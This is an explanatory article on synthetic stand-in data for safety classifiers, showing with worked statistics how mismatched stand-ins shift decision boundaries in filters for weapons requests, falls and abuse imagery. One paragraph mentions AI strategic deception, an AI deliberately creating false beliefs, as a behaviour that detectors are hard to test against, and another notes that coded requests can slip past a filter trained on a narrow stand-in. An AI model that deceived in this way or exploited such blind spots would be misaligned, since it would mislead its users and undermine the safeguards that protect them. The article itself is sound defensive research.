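# Synthetic stand-ins for unavailable data and how they distort learned decision boundaries

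## Why real examples are missing and what a decision boundary is

Synthetic data is artificially generated to resemble data collected from the world. It can supplement collected data or serve as a surrogate for it (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026, *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*). Surrogates matter a good deal in safety work because a safety classifier, a program that sorts inputs into those to flag and those to pass, often has to recognise things its builders have no real examples of. The builders then make a stand-in, which is synthetic data used in place of the missing examples. From this stand-in, the classifier learns a decision boundary, the line between what it flags and what it passes. If the stand-in differs from the real thing, the line may end up in the wrong place. Only some differences move the line, and the mathematics of classification can be used to identify them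 fairly exactly.

The builders of a filter that should stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons have plenty of examples of the benign class, the requests it should pass, such as students' questions about reaction rates and householders' questions about bleach. They may have almost no examples of the dangerous class, the requests it should flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such a filter on text that a language model wrote from a list of rules. Their employer, Anthropic, faced a similar shortage when it built a filter for nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, the agency had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They therefore tested the filter on hundreds of synthetic prompts, where it caught 94.8%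 of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, it then flagged some conversations about Middle East news that Anthropic judged benign.

### Why nobody has the examples

Real examples are sometimes missing because the events are rare. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that collisions and near misses are so sparse in driving logs that the imbalance hampers both training and evaluation.

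Other examples are dangerous to collect. A detector that calls for help when an old person falls should learn from old people falling, but no one can ask them to do that. *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System* describes one such detector, for which volunteers aged 45 or younger fell onto a spongy cushion. The paper acknowledges that the cushion absorbed the impact, so the recorded accelerations did not match those of a real fall. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* cites work by Bagalà and colleagues in which some algorithms that had done well on acted falls did notably worse on real ones.

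The law makes a third group of examples unavailable. Child sexual abuse images are illegal to possess, so Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, could only run their models on an isolated server at the Polish agency that holds such material, and never saw the images themselves. Pretraining on legal adult pornography alone lowered accuracy on the real material, while pretraining on adult pornography and ordinary photographs together raised it slightly, from 89.57% to 90.17%. Synthetic images don't avoid the legal problem in Britain, where the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that AI-generated abuse images are also illegal. Even testing whether a model can produce them has exposed companies to legal risk, as the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government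 amendments*. The Act lets ministers authorise such testing.

Privacy is another barrier, because hospitals cannot freely share the records that a medical classifier needs. Britain's National Health Service therefore piloted a release of synthetic emergency-room data, as *Synthetic Data* (2023) describes. Jordon and colleagues (2022) warn in *Synthetic Data – what, why and how?* that outliers and improbable events are the hardest to reproduce while keeping the original data private. This is a particular problem for safety uses.

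Finally, the examples may not exist yet, or nobody may be able to recognise them with confidence. Testing a detector for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome, requires cases that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacked such cases. For example, a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions.

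The reason real examples are missing also determines how a classifier can be tested. Rare events eventually occur and can then be used for testing. When the material is illegal to possess, an agency that lawfully holds it can run someone else's classifier on it. When no system has yet shown the behaviour, there are no real examples to test the classifier on.

### How builders make a stand-in

One method fits a probability distribution to the available real data and draws new samples from it. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023) compare four such generators in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*. The four include the Gaussian copula, which models each variable separately and then links them through correlations, and neural networks trained to produce table rows.

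Interpolation is simpler. It creates a new dangerous case on the line between two known ones, so it needs at least a few real cases and cannot produce any outside the region they span.

Rendering produces images from three-dimensional models, and compositing pastes an object into a real photograph. In *Objects of violence*, Kermode, Akturk and colleagues (2020) rendered munitions to train image classifiers for human rights investigations because too few photographs of the weapons existed. Simulation computes a whole course of events. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) discusses a dataset of 691 traffic accidents that one team staged in a driving simulator from official crash reports.

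The newest method is to have a language model write the examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) gave a model a one-line task, a definition of the class and one hand-written contrasting example, then requested batches of new conversations until each class had 300.

All these methods fill the gap in the data with assumptions. Cofone and colleagues argue that the reliability of those assumptions matters at least as much as the amount of collected data used. A simulation of a game whose rules are fully known can be accurate with no collected data, while a generator fitted to real records can produce misleading data if the assumptions behind the fit are wrong.

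### The best possible boundary

To say that a stand-in moves a boundary, one needs to know where the boundary belongs. Let x be an input, for instance the text of a request or a list of measurements taken from it. Real dangerous inputs have the density p1(x) and real benign ones the density p0(x); a density states how thickly the inputs of a class lie around x. The base rate π is the share of all real inputs that are dangerous. Bayes' rule then gives the label probability η(x), the probability that an input is dangerous given that it is x:

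η(x) = π p1(x) / [π p1(x) + (1 − π) p0(x)]

Suppose a classifier flags every input at x. It is wrong about the benign ones, a fraction 1 − η(x). If it passes them all, it is wrong about the dangerous ones, a fraction η(x). The error is therefore lowest when the classifier flags wherever η(x) exceeds one half and passes wherever it falls below. No amount of data or computing power can improve on this rule, because what error remains comes from inputs that either class could have produced. Its dividing line is the Bayes-optimal boundary, where η(x) equals one half, or equivalently where

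π p1(x) = (1 − π) p0(x)

Dividing both sides by π p0(x) leaves the likelihood ratio, p1(x)/p0(x), on the left and (1 − π)/π on the right. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly x indicates the dangerous class. The right-hand side is the threshold for flagging x, and it rises as dangerous cases become rarer.

This treats both mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true of weapons or of falls. Let a miss (a dangerous input that passes) cost M and a false alarm (a benign input that the filter flags) cost F. Flagging at x now costs F(1 − η(x)) on average and passing costs M η(x). The two balance where

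p1(x) / p0(x) = (F/M) × (1 − π)/π

Expensive misses lower the bar and push the boundary into benign territory.

For example, suppose benign inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and dangerous inputs follow N(3,1). The likelihood ratio of dangerous to benign is then exp(3x − 4.5). If the base rates are equal and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for this ratio is 1, so 3x − 4.5 = 0 and the boundary is at x = 1.5, midway between the means. For any other threshold t, the boundary is at x = 1.5 + ln(t)/3.

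| Base rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Boundary | Dangerous inputs missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.73 | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.03 | 51.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.26 | 23.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

In the third row, where one input in a hundred is dangerous and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the classifier with the fewest errors misses half the dangerous inputs. This tends to be hard to see with synthetic training sets, because builders who can generate any number of examples often generate equal numbers per class, as Checkervarty did. Training on such a set puts the boundary at 1.5. At a base rate of 1%, that is the right place only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the builder may never have made that judgement.

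The harm from a misplaced boundary depends on the inputs that lie between it and the Bayes-optimal boundary. The excess error is how much more often a classifier errs on real data than the Bayes-optimal one. Xu and colleagues write it as the average of |2η(x) − 1| over real inputs, with inputs on which the two classifiers agree counted as zero. Close to the Bayes-optimal boundary, η is near one half, so |2η(x) − 1| is near zero. With equal base rates and costs, moving the boundary from 1.5 to 1.6 therefore adds only 0.1 percentage points of error, while moving it five times as far, to 2.0, adds 2.4 points.

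### Distances and shifts

Let q1 be the density of the stand-in that replaces p1. The literature measures the distance between two such distributions in several ways, two of which recur. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Wasserstein distance (strictly, Wasserstein-1) treats one distribution as a heap of sand and measures how far, on average, the grains must travel to form the other.

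Suppose the examples in a stand-in are too blatant, so that they follow N(4,1) while the real dangerous class follows N(3,1). All the probability mass has to move by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The total variation distance is 0.38, because the event on which the two distributions differ most, x > 3.5, has probability 69% under the stand-in and 31% under the real class. The two measures can also give very different results. If real values were always even multiples of 0.001 and synthetic ones always odd multiples, the Wasserstein distance could be as small as 0.001 while the total variation distance was 1. Neither measure depends on where the decision boundary is, so neither is enough on its own to determine whether a stand-in has moved it.

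In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while η stays the same. A filter trained on English requests and then used on requests in forty languages undergoes covariate shift if a given request is as likely to be dangerous as before. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) bases its theory on the assumption that real and synthetic inputs may have different distributions but share one η.

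In concept shift, η changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. One can read Anthropic's Middle East episode as an example. Once war was in the news, many more ordinary people wrote about nuclear weapons, so the benign density p0 rose around those words and the probability that such a conversation was dangerous fell. A builder who replaces only the dangerous class generally causes concept shift too, because η depends on the ratio of the two densities and q1 has replaced p1 in that ratio. Results that assume a shared η do not automatically cover that case.

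### Training on a stand-in and testing on one

Builders use stand-ins both to train models and to test them. Stand-ins used in training shape the decision boundary, while those used in testing can distort only the reported error.

The usual check on a training stand-in is called "train on synthetic, test on real". The builder trains a classifier on the synthetic data, measures its error on held-out real examples and, where possible, compares it with a classifier trained on real data. The blatant stand-in shows why testing on real data matters. With equal base rates and costs, training on N(0,1) against N(4,1) puts the boundary at 2. A synthetic test drawn from the same two distributions gives an error of 2.3%, but the error on real data is 9.1%, when the best achievable is 6.7%. The flaw that moved the boundary also made the synthetic test easier, and the builder lacks the real examples needed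 to expose it.

A stand-in used for testing has to meet a different standard. For tests of driving systems, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) ask in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* whether a synthetic image causes the same safety-relevant mistakes as a real scene of the same description. Pixel-level likeness does not guarantee this, and some pixel-level differences are harmless, such as blur on a pedestrian too far away to matter.

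Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that synthetic prompts were used to both train and test the nuclear filter. Anthropic describes them as tests, but the team refined the filter after each round and tested again, so the prompts influenced the boundary either way. By Anthropic's figures, the filter labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were missing 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, which means that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. The share of dangerous conversations in real traffic is tiny. If it were one in ten thousand, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

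## Which replacements leave the best boundary unchanged

A stand-in with exactly the same distribution as the real dangerous class would put the boundary in the right place. Builders without real examples cannot aim for that, but they don't strictly need it. Because a classifier gives only a yes or a no for each input, an input can be far more or less common in the stand-in than in the real class without changing any of the answers.

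### The sign condition

Suppose a builder replaces p1 with q1 and keeps everything else, including the real benign examples and the base rate. On real data, the classifier with the fewest errors flags x when π p1(x) exceeds (1 − π) p0(x). Given unlimited training data and the freedom to draw any boundary, a classifier trained on the stand-in flags x when π q1(x) exceeds (1 − π) p0(x). The two classifiers agree at x if these two differences have the same sign:

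π p1(x) − (1 − π) p0(x)

π q1(x) − (1 − π) p0(x)

The best boundary is unchanged if the signs agree everywhere except on a set of inputs with probability zero. This means that q1(x) must be on the same side of the threshold (1 − π) p0(x)/π as p1(x), but its distance from the threshold doesn't matter. Setting q1 = p1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

Nowak (2009), in *Lecture 5*, makes the same point about the label probability η. An estimate of η can be arbitrarily wrong far from where η crosses one half, and the classifier built on it will be just as good. He therefore calls classification easier than regression, which here means estimating η itself. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, formalize the condition by assuming that, at every input, the label probabilities in the two datasets lie on the same side of one half. In one of their examples,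 crowdsourced labelling, volunteers may be much less accurate than experts, but if they are right more than half the time on each question, their majority answer converges on the experts' answer.

### How much error a mismatch can add

When the signs disagree somewhere, the total variation distance between p1 and q1 limits the damage. Let R(g) be the error of a classifier g on real data and S(g) its error on the synthetic mixture, in which q1 has replaced p1:

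R(g) = π P1(g passes x) + (1 − π) P0(g flags x)

S(g) = π Q1(g passes x) + (1 − π) P0(g flags x)

Here P1, Q1 and P0 are probabilities under p1, q1 and p0. R and S have identical benign parts, so for any classifier g, R(g) and S(g) differ by π times the gap between P1 and Q1 on a single event. Total variation is the largest such gap, so R(g) and S(g) differ by at most π TV(p1, q1).

Now let g be the Bayes-optimal classifier and h the one that does best on the synthetic mixture. Adding and subtracting their synthetic errors gives

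R(h) − R(g) = [R(h) − S(h)] + [S(h) − S(g)] + [S(g) − R(g)]

The outer brackets are each at most π TV(p1, q1). The middle one is zero or negative, because no classifier has a lower synthetic error than h. Hence

excess error ≤ 2π TV(p1, q1)

Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Decisions*, uses the same add-and-subtract argument for arbitrary costs. If a miss costs M, the excess cost here is at most 2πM TV(p1, q1).

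No smaller constant would work in general. If the stand-in duplicates the benign class, the real dangerous inputs lie elsewhere, and the base rate is just over one half, the classifier flags every benign input. If a trace of benign data lies where the real dangerous inputs are, the classifier also passes every dangerous input. Its error is then nearly 100%, and the bound is just over 100%.

Most stand-ins do far better than the bound, and how much better depends on where the mismatch lies. In the earlier example, benign inputs follow N(0,1), dangerous ones follow N(3,1), the base rates are equal and the best boundary is at 1.5. A uniform distribution from 1.5 to 6.5 is a crude stand-in for the dangerous class. Its mean is 4 instead of 3, its variance is about twice as large, and its total variation distance from N(3,1) is 0.36. But its density is 0.2 throughout, while the benign density is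 0.13 at 1.5 and falls from there, so the classifier flags everything between 1.5 and 6.5. Below 1.5 the training data contain only benign examples, so the classifier correctly passes everything. It also passes everything above 6.5, where the stand-in has no examples. That is wrong, but only about 0.02% of real dangerous inputs lie there.

For the opposite case, suppose 98% of the real dangerous class follows N(3,1) and the other 2% follows N(−5, 0.5²). The second group might be requests written in a code that the builder has never seen. The stand-in, N(3,1) alone, has a total variation distance of only 0.02 from the real class, yet a classifier trained on it misses the whole second group. Around −5, real dangerous inputs outnumber benign ones by about ten thousand to one, but the training data contain almost nothing there except an occasional benign example. The Bayes-optimal classifier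 would also flag inputs below about −3.7 and would catch more than 99% of the group.

| Real dangerous class | Stand-in | Total variation | Bound on excess error | Actual excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | Uniform from 1.5 to 6.5 | 0.36 | 36 points | 0.01 points |
| N(3,1) | N(4,1) | 0.38 | 38 points | 2.4 points |
| 98% N(3,1), 2% N(−5, 0.5²) | N(3,1) | 0.02 | 2 points | 1.0 point |

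The uniform distribution and N(4,1), the blatant stand-in from before, are about equally far from the real class, but N(4,1) adds about two hundred times as much error. In the last row, the bound is fairly tight, and both figures look small because the error rate counts every miss equally. If the coded requests came from the most capable attackers, one percentage point would understate the loss.

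A low base rate makes the bound even smaller, but the guarantee is then of little use to someone who wants to catch dangerous inputs. At a base rate of 1%, a total variation distance of 0.36 guarantees an excess error below about 0.7 percentage points, but a filter that flags nothing has an error of only 1%.

### One threshold at a time

The uniform stand-in works because it starts exactly at 1.5. If it ran from 2 to 7, the boundary would be at 2 and the excess error would be 2.4 points. A builder without real examples cannot know where to start it, though domain knowledge may help. An expert who cannot say how often a type of request occurs may still be able to say whether it is more often dangerous than not. Answering that is much easier than estimating the full distribution, but it can still be hard for borderline requests.

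Even a well-placed stand-in satisfies the sign condition only for a particular base rate and a particular pair of costs, because changing either moves the best boundary. With costs included, the comparison is between πM q1(x) and (1 − π)F p0(x), where M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. If the filter's operator decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best boundary moves from 1.5 to 0.73. The uniform stand-in has no examples below 1.5, so the classifier's boundary stays at 1.5, and the filter misses 6.7% of dangerous inputs instead of the achievable 1.2%. The average cost per input is equivalent to about 0.37 false alarms, compared with an achievable 0.17. With equal costs and a base rate of 1%, the classifier's boundary moves to 3.25 instead of the best value of 3.03, and the filter misses 60% of dangerous inputs instead of 51%.

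A stand-in leaves the best boundary unchanged at every threshold only if p1 and q1 are equal at every input that benign users also produce. If they differ at such an input, some threshold falls between them, and the two classifiers disagree there. Operators often adjust a filter's threshold after training, so a stand-in that gave the right boundary at the original setting may give a wrong one at the new setting.

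### Correct labels can still change the label probability

Correct labels alone do not make a stand-in safe. Even if every synthetic dangerous example really is dangerous and every benign example really is benign, the replacement may change η as well as the mix of inputs. It is covariate shift only if η stays the same.

Correctly labeled replacements leave the best boundary unchanged where the classes do not overlap. Whether a photograph contains a certain munition usually depends only on the photograph, so η, the probability of the positive class given the input, is 0 or 1, and a correct label reproduces it. But where both classes can produce the same input, η is a proportion, such as the share of people sending a given text who are dangerous. No single label can record that share, and replacing one class's density changes it.

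At x = 1.75, the real dangerous density is 0.183 and the benign density is 0.086, so with equal base rates an input there has a 68% chance of being dangerous. The blatant stand-in, N(4,1), has a density of only 0.032 at that point. In the training data, an input at 1.75 therefore has a 27% chance of being dangerous, and the classifier learns to pass it. Every label was correct, but there were too few dangerous examples at 1.75 because whoever wrote the stand-in concentrated on more obvious cases.

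If a builder replaces only the dangerous class, η stays the same at an input only if q1 equals p1 there or no benign input ever occurs there. The sign condition is weaker, since it only requires η to stay on the same side of one half.

One method keeps η nearly unchanged while letting the inputs change freely. A generator produces unlabelled inputs, and a model trained on real labelled data then labels them. Xu and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with a sufficiently good generator, the resulting loss shrinks to zero as the number of real labelled examples grows. For the problems in this field, however, the labelling model needs real dangerous examples, which nobody has.

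### When the distribution of inputs stops mattering

Xu and colleagues also have a more general theorem, which separates the faults of a stand-in and includes the limits of the classifier itself. They fix a model class, the set of boundaries that the classifier is able to draw, such as all straight lines. They then take the best classifier in the class according to the synthetic data and the best according to the real data, and compare their errors on real inputs. The difference, U, is the price of having trained on the stand-in. Writing η_s for the label probability in the synthetic data, their Theorem 2 states that

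U ≤ 2D + 4Λ‖η_s − η‖ + 4Υ

D measures the mismatch between real and synthetic inputs only where it could affect the outcome. It compares the real and synthetic averages of |2η_s(x) − 1| over the region where a best-in-class classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier for the synthetic data. If there is no such region, D is zero however much the synthetic inputs differ from the real ones.

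The middle term is the product of Λ and ‖η_s − η‖, the root-mean-square error in the label probability. Λ is the probability, on real inputs, that the best classifier in the class differs from the best of all classifiers. This probability is computed for both real and synthetic data, and Λ is the larger value. If the class is flexible enough, Λ is zero, and the term is zero whatever the size of the errors in η.

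Υ averages |η_s(x) − η(x)| over the real inputs where the two label probabilities, η_s(x) and η(x), fall on opposite sides of one half. It is zero when the sign condition holds, and using a more flexible classifier does not reduce it.

For the blatant stand-in N(4,1) and a class containing every possible threshold, the theorem bounds the excess error at about 14 percentage points. The total variation bound was 38 points, and the actual excess error was 2.4. The theorem's bound is still loose, but it is tighter than the total variation bound because it excludes most of the mismatch far from the boundary.

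Corollary 1 of the same paper shows that U is zero for any distribution of synthetic inputs if the model class contains the Bayes-optimal classifier and the sign condition holds at every input. In Example 1, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and η is 4/5 to the right of zero and 1/5 to the left. A share 1 − α of the real inputs lies on the right, compared with α of the synthetic inputs. With α = 0.1, 90% of the real inputs are on the right and 90% of the synthetic ones are on the left, a total variation distance of 0.8. Both datasets still lead to the same rule, which flags inputs above zero and errs on one input in five, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve.

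The corollary's claim about "any distribution" is reliable only if the synthetic data cover the places where real inputs fall, a condition the corollary leaves unstated. If α is set to 0 in the example, every real input is on the right and every synthetic one is on the left. If the classifier can place its threshold anywhere between −1 and 1, all thresholds from 0 to 1 do equally well on the synthetic data, but the threshold at 1 flags nothing and errs on 80% of real inputs.

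Builders who release a dataset face a harder problem because they don't know which classifiers people will train on it. Xu and colleagues' bound for the worst case over all model classes includes both the full total variation distance between real and synthetic inputs and the error in η. Synthetic inputs can look unlike real ones when the classifier is flexible enough, so builders who can't be sure of that flexibility also have to consider how closely the inputs match.

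### Classifiers too simple for the true boundary

A classifier is misspecified when it cannot represent the rule it is meant to learn. It must then make some errors, and training places them where examples are scarce. The density of the inputs therefore affects the boundary even if the synthetic data perfectly preserves η, the probability of the label given the input.

Consider an alarm that can only go off above a chosen temperature, attached to equipment that is dangerous both when too cold and when too hot:

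| Reading | Chance of danger | Share of real readings | Share of synthetic readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Normal | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Hot | 90% | 30% | 30% |

A flexible classifier would flag only cold and hot readings, with an error of 10% on either dataset. The alarm can't do that, so its best setting on real data is to flag only hot readings, with an error of 18%. On the synthetic data, where half the readings are cold, its best setting is to flag everything. An alarm installed with that setting misclassifies 58% of real readings, even though the synthetic data had the correct chance of danger for each type of reading.

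Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the general result to the statistician Shimodaira. In 2000 he analysed what happens when the inputs change after a model has been fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Fitting a misspecified model gives the best approximation to the truth for the training inputs, which can be very different from the best approximation for the inputs encountered in use. A correctly specified model does not have this problem because, as Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss at every input, and so the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs.

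Shimodaira's remedy was importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of the real input density to the training density. In the temperature example, cold readings would get a weight of 0.2, normal readings 3 and hot ones 1, and the alarm would return to its best real setting. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still describes this as a standard strategy. Importance weighting relies on knowing the density ratio and on η being the same in both datasets. If a builder has replaced only the dangerous class, weighting the inputs does not restore the correct proportion of danger at each input.

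Xu and colleagues tested the role of the model class in a simulation with two features and a curved true boundary. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat surface, on three sets of inputs: the raw features, the raw features plus their squares, and the exponentials and cubes that appear in the true rule. The third set made the model correctly specified. Random forests or neural networks supplied the synthetic labels. When the synthetic features had the real distribution, the gap between training on synthetic and on real data shrank towards zero for all three sets. When the team drew the features uniformly from the same region, the gap still vanished for the correctly specified model but levelled off above zero for the other two, even with up to 32,000 examples.

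This is good evidence for the theory, though in a setting built to match it. Their experiment on images of handwritten digits is closer to practice but harder to interpret. They trained three neural networks on digits from an imperfect generator, and the largest lost the least accuracy compared with training on real images. This result is at most consistent with the theory, because nobody knows whether any of the three networks can represent the true rule.

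Large networks are probably close enough to correctly specified that input density matters less. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest this explains why others have found models with very many parameters to be robust. They also cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the training examples affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. But they point out that highly flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when a model can represent only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They prove that kernel ridge regression, a flexible method, converges to the best approximation for the training inputs when it is misspecified and used without the weighting, just as Shimodaira's simpler models did. The concern is more immediate for probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations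 as input, because they are often linear, much like the support vector machine with the raw features.

U only compares classifiers within the same model class, so a U of zero doesn't mean the classifier is useful. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the classifier can only flag everything or flag nothing, and noisy synthetic labels lead it to the same choice as real ones. U is therefore zero, but neither option works as a filter.

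### Exaggerating both classes equally

The blatant stand-in moved the boundary from 1.5 to 2 because it pushed the dangerous class outwards and left the benign class where it was. If the builder had also pushed the benign class outwards by the same amount, to N(−1,1), the midpoint between the two would have stayed at 1.5. The boundary would then be correct even though each class would have a total variation distance of 0.38 from its real counterpart.

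Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, study this situation in any number of dimensions. The real classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ, equal base rates and the same spread in all directions, so the best boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to μ. Synthetic classes centred on cμ and −cμ are symmetric about that surface and preserve it for every positive c. If the synthetic means point at right angles to μ instead, the error is as high as it can be, because the synthetic classes then differ only in a direction in which the real classes do not.

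Exaggeration can even help when data are scarce, because a larger c makes the label probability change more steeply at the boundary, so fewer examples fall in the ambiguous zone. In simulations with the smaller of two sample sizes, accuracy was 75.6% for c = 0.5, 88.7% for c = 1 and 94.0% for c = 1.5, compared with 90.2% for ten real examples. With the larger samples, accuracy ranged only from 95.1% to 97.4%, which is consistent with all three stand-ins leading to the same boundary and differing only in how many examples a classifier needs to find it.

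Cai and Wei quantify this effect for a much wider range of distributions, provided that the inputs in the two datasets cover the same region. On top of the sign condition they require that

|η_s(x) − 1/2| ≥ C |η(x) − 1/2|^γ

The exponent γ describes how quickly the training labels become uninformative near the boundary. Ignoring constants, n stand-in examples are as useful as n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) real ones, where d is the number of features and β, which is at most 1, measures the smoothness of η. With two features and β = 1, ten thousand stand-in examples are equivalent to about ten thousand real ones if γ = 1, but only about 460 if γ = 2. Both stand-ins satisfy the sign condition and would give the same boundary with unlimited data. To judge whether a finite set is large enough, a builder also needs to know γ, which cannot be estimated without real examples.

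Like the uniform stand-in before it, the symmetric result requires equal base rates and equal costs. At a base rate of 1%, training on N(−1,1) and N(4,1) puts the boundary at 2.42 when it should be at 3.03. The best boundary can also change when attackers can alter each feature of an input by up to ε, the case that mainly interested Ouyang and colleagues. The best synthetic means then lie along μ with ε subtracted from every component, rather than along μ itself, so a stand-in that is ideal for ordinary inputs may be wrong for a filter under attack.

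## Stand-ins that match only means and covariances

A builder with no examples of the dangerous class may still know the average of each feature (the mean) and how the features vary together (the covariance), for instance from summary statistics that a hospital can release without releasing records. The builder can then use moment matching, which means building a stand-in with the same mean and covariance as the real data. The stand-in is usually a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, which most of the examples so far used for convenience. Some methods for adapting a classifier without its original training data also rely on a Gaussian summary of that data.

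A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using one adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those two facts. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, use Gaussian samples for this reason when they want data with no other structure. But a Gaussian is still symmetric, with a single peak and thin tails, and a real dangerous class may have none of these properties.

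### Linear and quadratic discriminants

Let the dangerous class have mean μ1 and covariance matrix Σ1, and the benign class μ0 and Σ0. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from a class mean, relative to the spread of the class:

D1²(x) = (x − μ1)ᵀ Σ1⁻¹ (x − μ1)

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean, squared. D0² is the same for the benign class. If both classes are Gaussian, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

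ln[p1(x)/p0(x)] = ½[D0²(x) − D1²(x)] + ½ ln(|Σ0|/|Σ1|)

where the determinant |Σ| measures the overall spread of a class. When both mistakes cost the same, the best classifier flags x if this exceeds ln[(1 − π)/π].

If the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the last term vanishes and the squared terms in x cancel. With m as the midpoint between the two means, the classifier flags x when

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0) > ln[(1 − π)/π]

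This is the linear discriminant, and its boundary is a flat surface. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class or that largely repeat one another. Ronald Fisher reached the rule in 1936 by a different route, as *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) recounts. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, use the version for equal base rates, where the right-hand side is zero.

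If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and the rule is the quadratic discriminant. Its boundary is curved. With one feature, the boundary can be two points, and the classifier then flags both very low and very high values.

Even a flexible classifier, such as a large neural network, learns a linear or quadratic boundary when it trains on enough samples from two Gaussians, because no other boundary does better on those samples. If the builder replaces only the dangerous class, the network instead learns to compare a Gaussian with whatever density the real benign inputs have.

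### When the true shape makes no difference

The linear boundary is also correct for many classes that are not Gaussian. A distribution is elliptical if its density depends on x only through the squared Mahalanobis distance, so that its contours are ellipses. The Gaussian is one example, and the multivariate Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, is another. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Closed-form fractional radial links for elliptical Mahalanobis discriminant analysis*, starts from the log-odds for two elliptical classes of the same shape. If φ(D²) is the logarithm of the density as a function of squared distance, leaving out the overall-spread term, then

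ln[η/(1 − η)] = φ(D1²) − φ(D0²) + ½ ln(|Σ0|/|Σ1|) + ln[π/(1 − π)]

With equal base rates and a shared covariance, the last two terms are zero. If the density also decreases with distance, φ(D1²) exceeds φ(D0²) exactly when D1² is smaller than D0². The best rule is then the linear discriminant again, however heavy the tails are: it flags every input that is closer to the dangerous mean than to the benign one. Cai and Liu credit this extension to Fang and Anderson. A Gaussian stand-in for each class therefore satisfies the sign condition, though it may get the label probability badly wrong.

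The argument depends on the threshold being zero. When dangerous inputs are rare, φ(D1²) must exceed φ(D0²) by a fixed amount, and the shape of φ determines how far x must move to reach it.

Two Laplace distributions show how much this can matter. A Laplace density has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, so its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. With variance 1 and mean c, it is (1/√2) exp(−√2|x − c|). Let the benign class have mean 0 and the dangerous class mean 3. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

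√2 (|x| − |x − 3|)

which is zero at 1.5, just as for the Gaussians with the same means and variances. At equal base rates, the Gaussian stand-ins therefore give exactly the right boundary. But the Laplace expression stops rising at x = 3, where it reaches 3√2, or about 4.24. At a base rate of 1%, an input needs ln 99, or about 4.60, before flagging it reduces the number of errors. No input gets there, so the rule with the fewest errors flags nothing. The Gaussian log-ratio, 3x − 4.5, keeps rising forever and passes 4.60 at x = 3.03.

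| Base rate | Gaussian boundary | Best rule for the Laplace data | Share of flags that would be correct on Gaussian data | Share that are correct on Laplace data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | Flag above 1.50 | 93% | 94% |
| 1% | 3.03 | Flag nothing | 80% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 4.57 | Flag nothing | 70% | 0.7% |

In the last row, a builder who trusts the Gaussian expects seven in ten flags to be correct, but fewer than one in a hundred are. Extreme benign inputs are far more common under the Laplace distribution, and at low base rates the boundary lies among the extremes. The Gaussian classifier is also most confident where it is least reliable. At a base rate of 1%, it gives an input at x = 5 a 99.7% probability of being dangerous, but the correct figure is 41%.

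The damage also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the best Laplace rule flags nothing until a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best boundary is 2.31 and the Gaussian one is 2.26, which is close enough for most purposes. At a base rate of 0.01%, the best rule flags nothing until a miss is about 144 times as bad.

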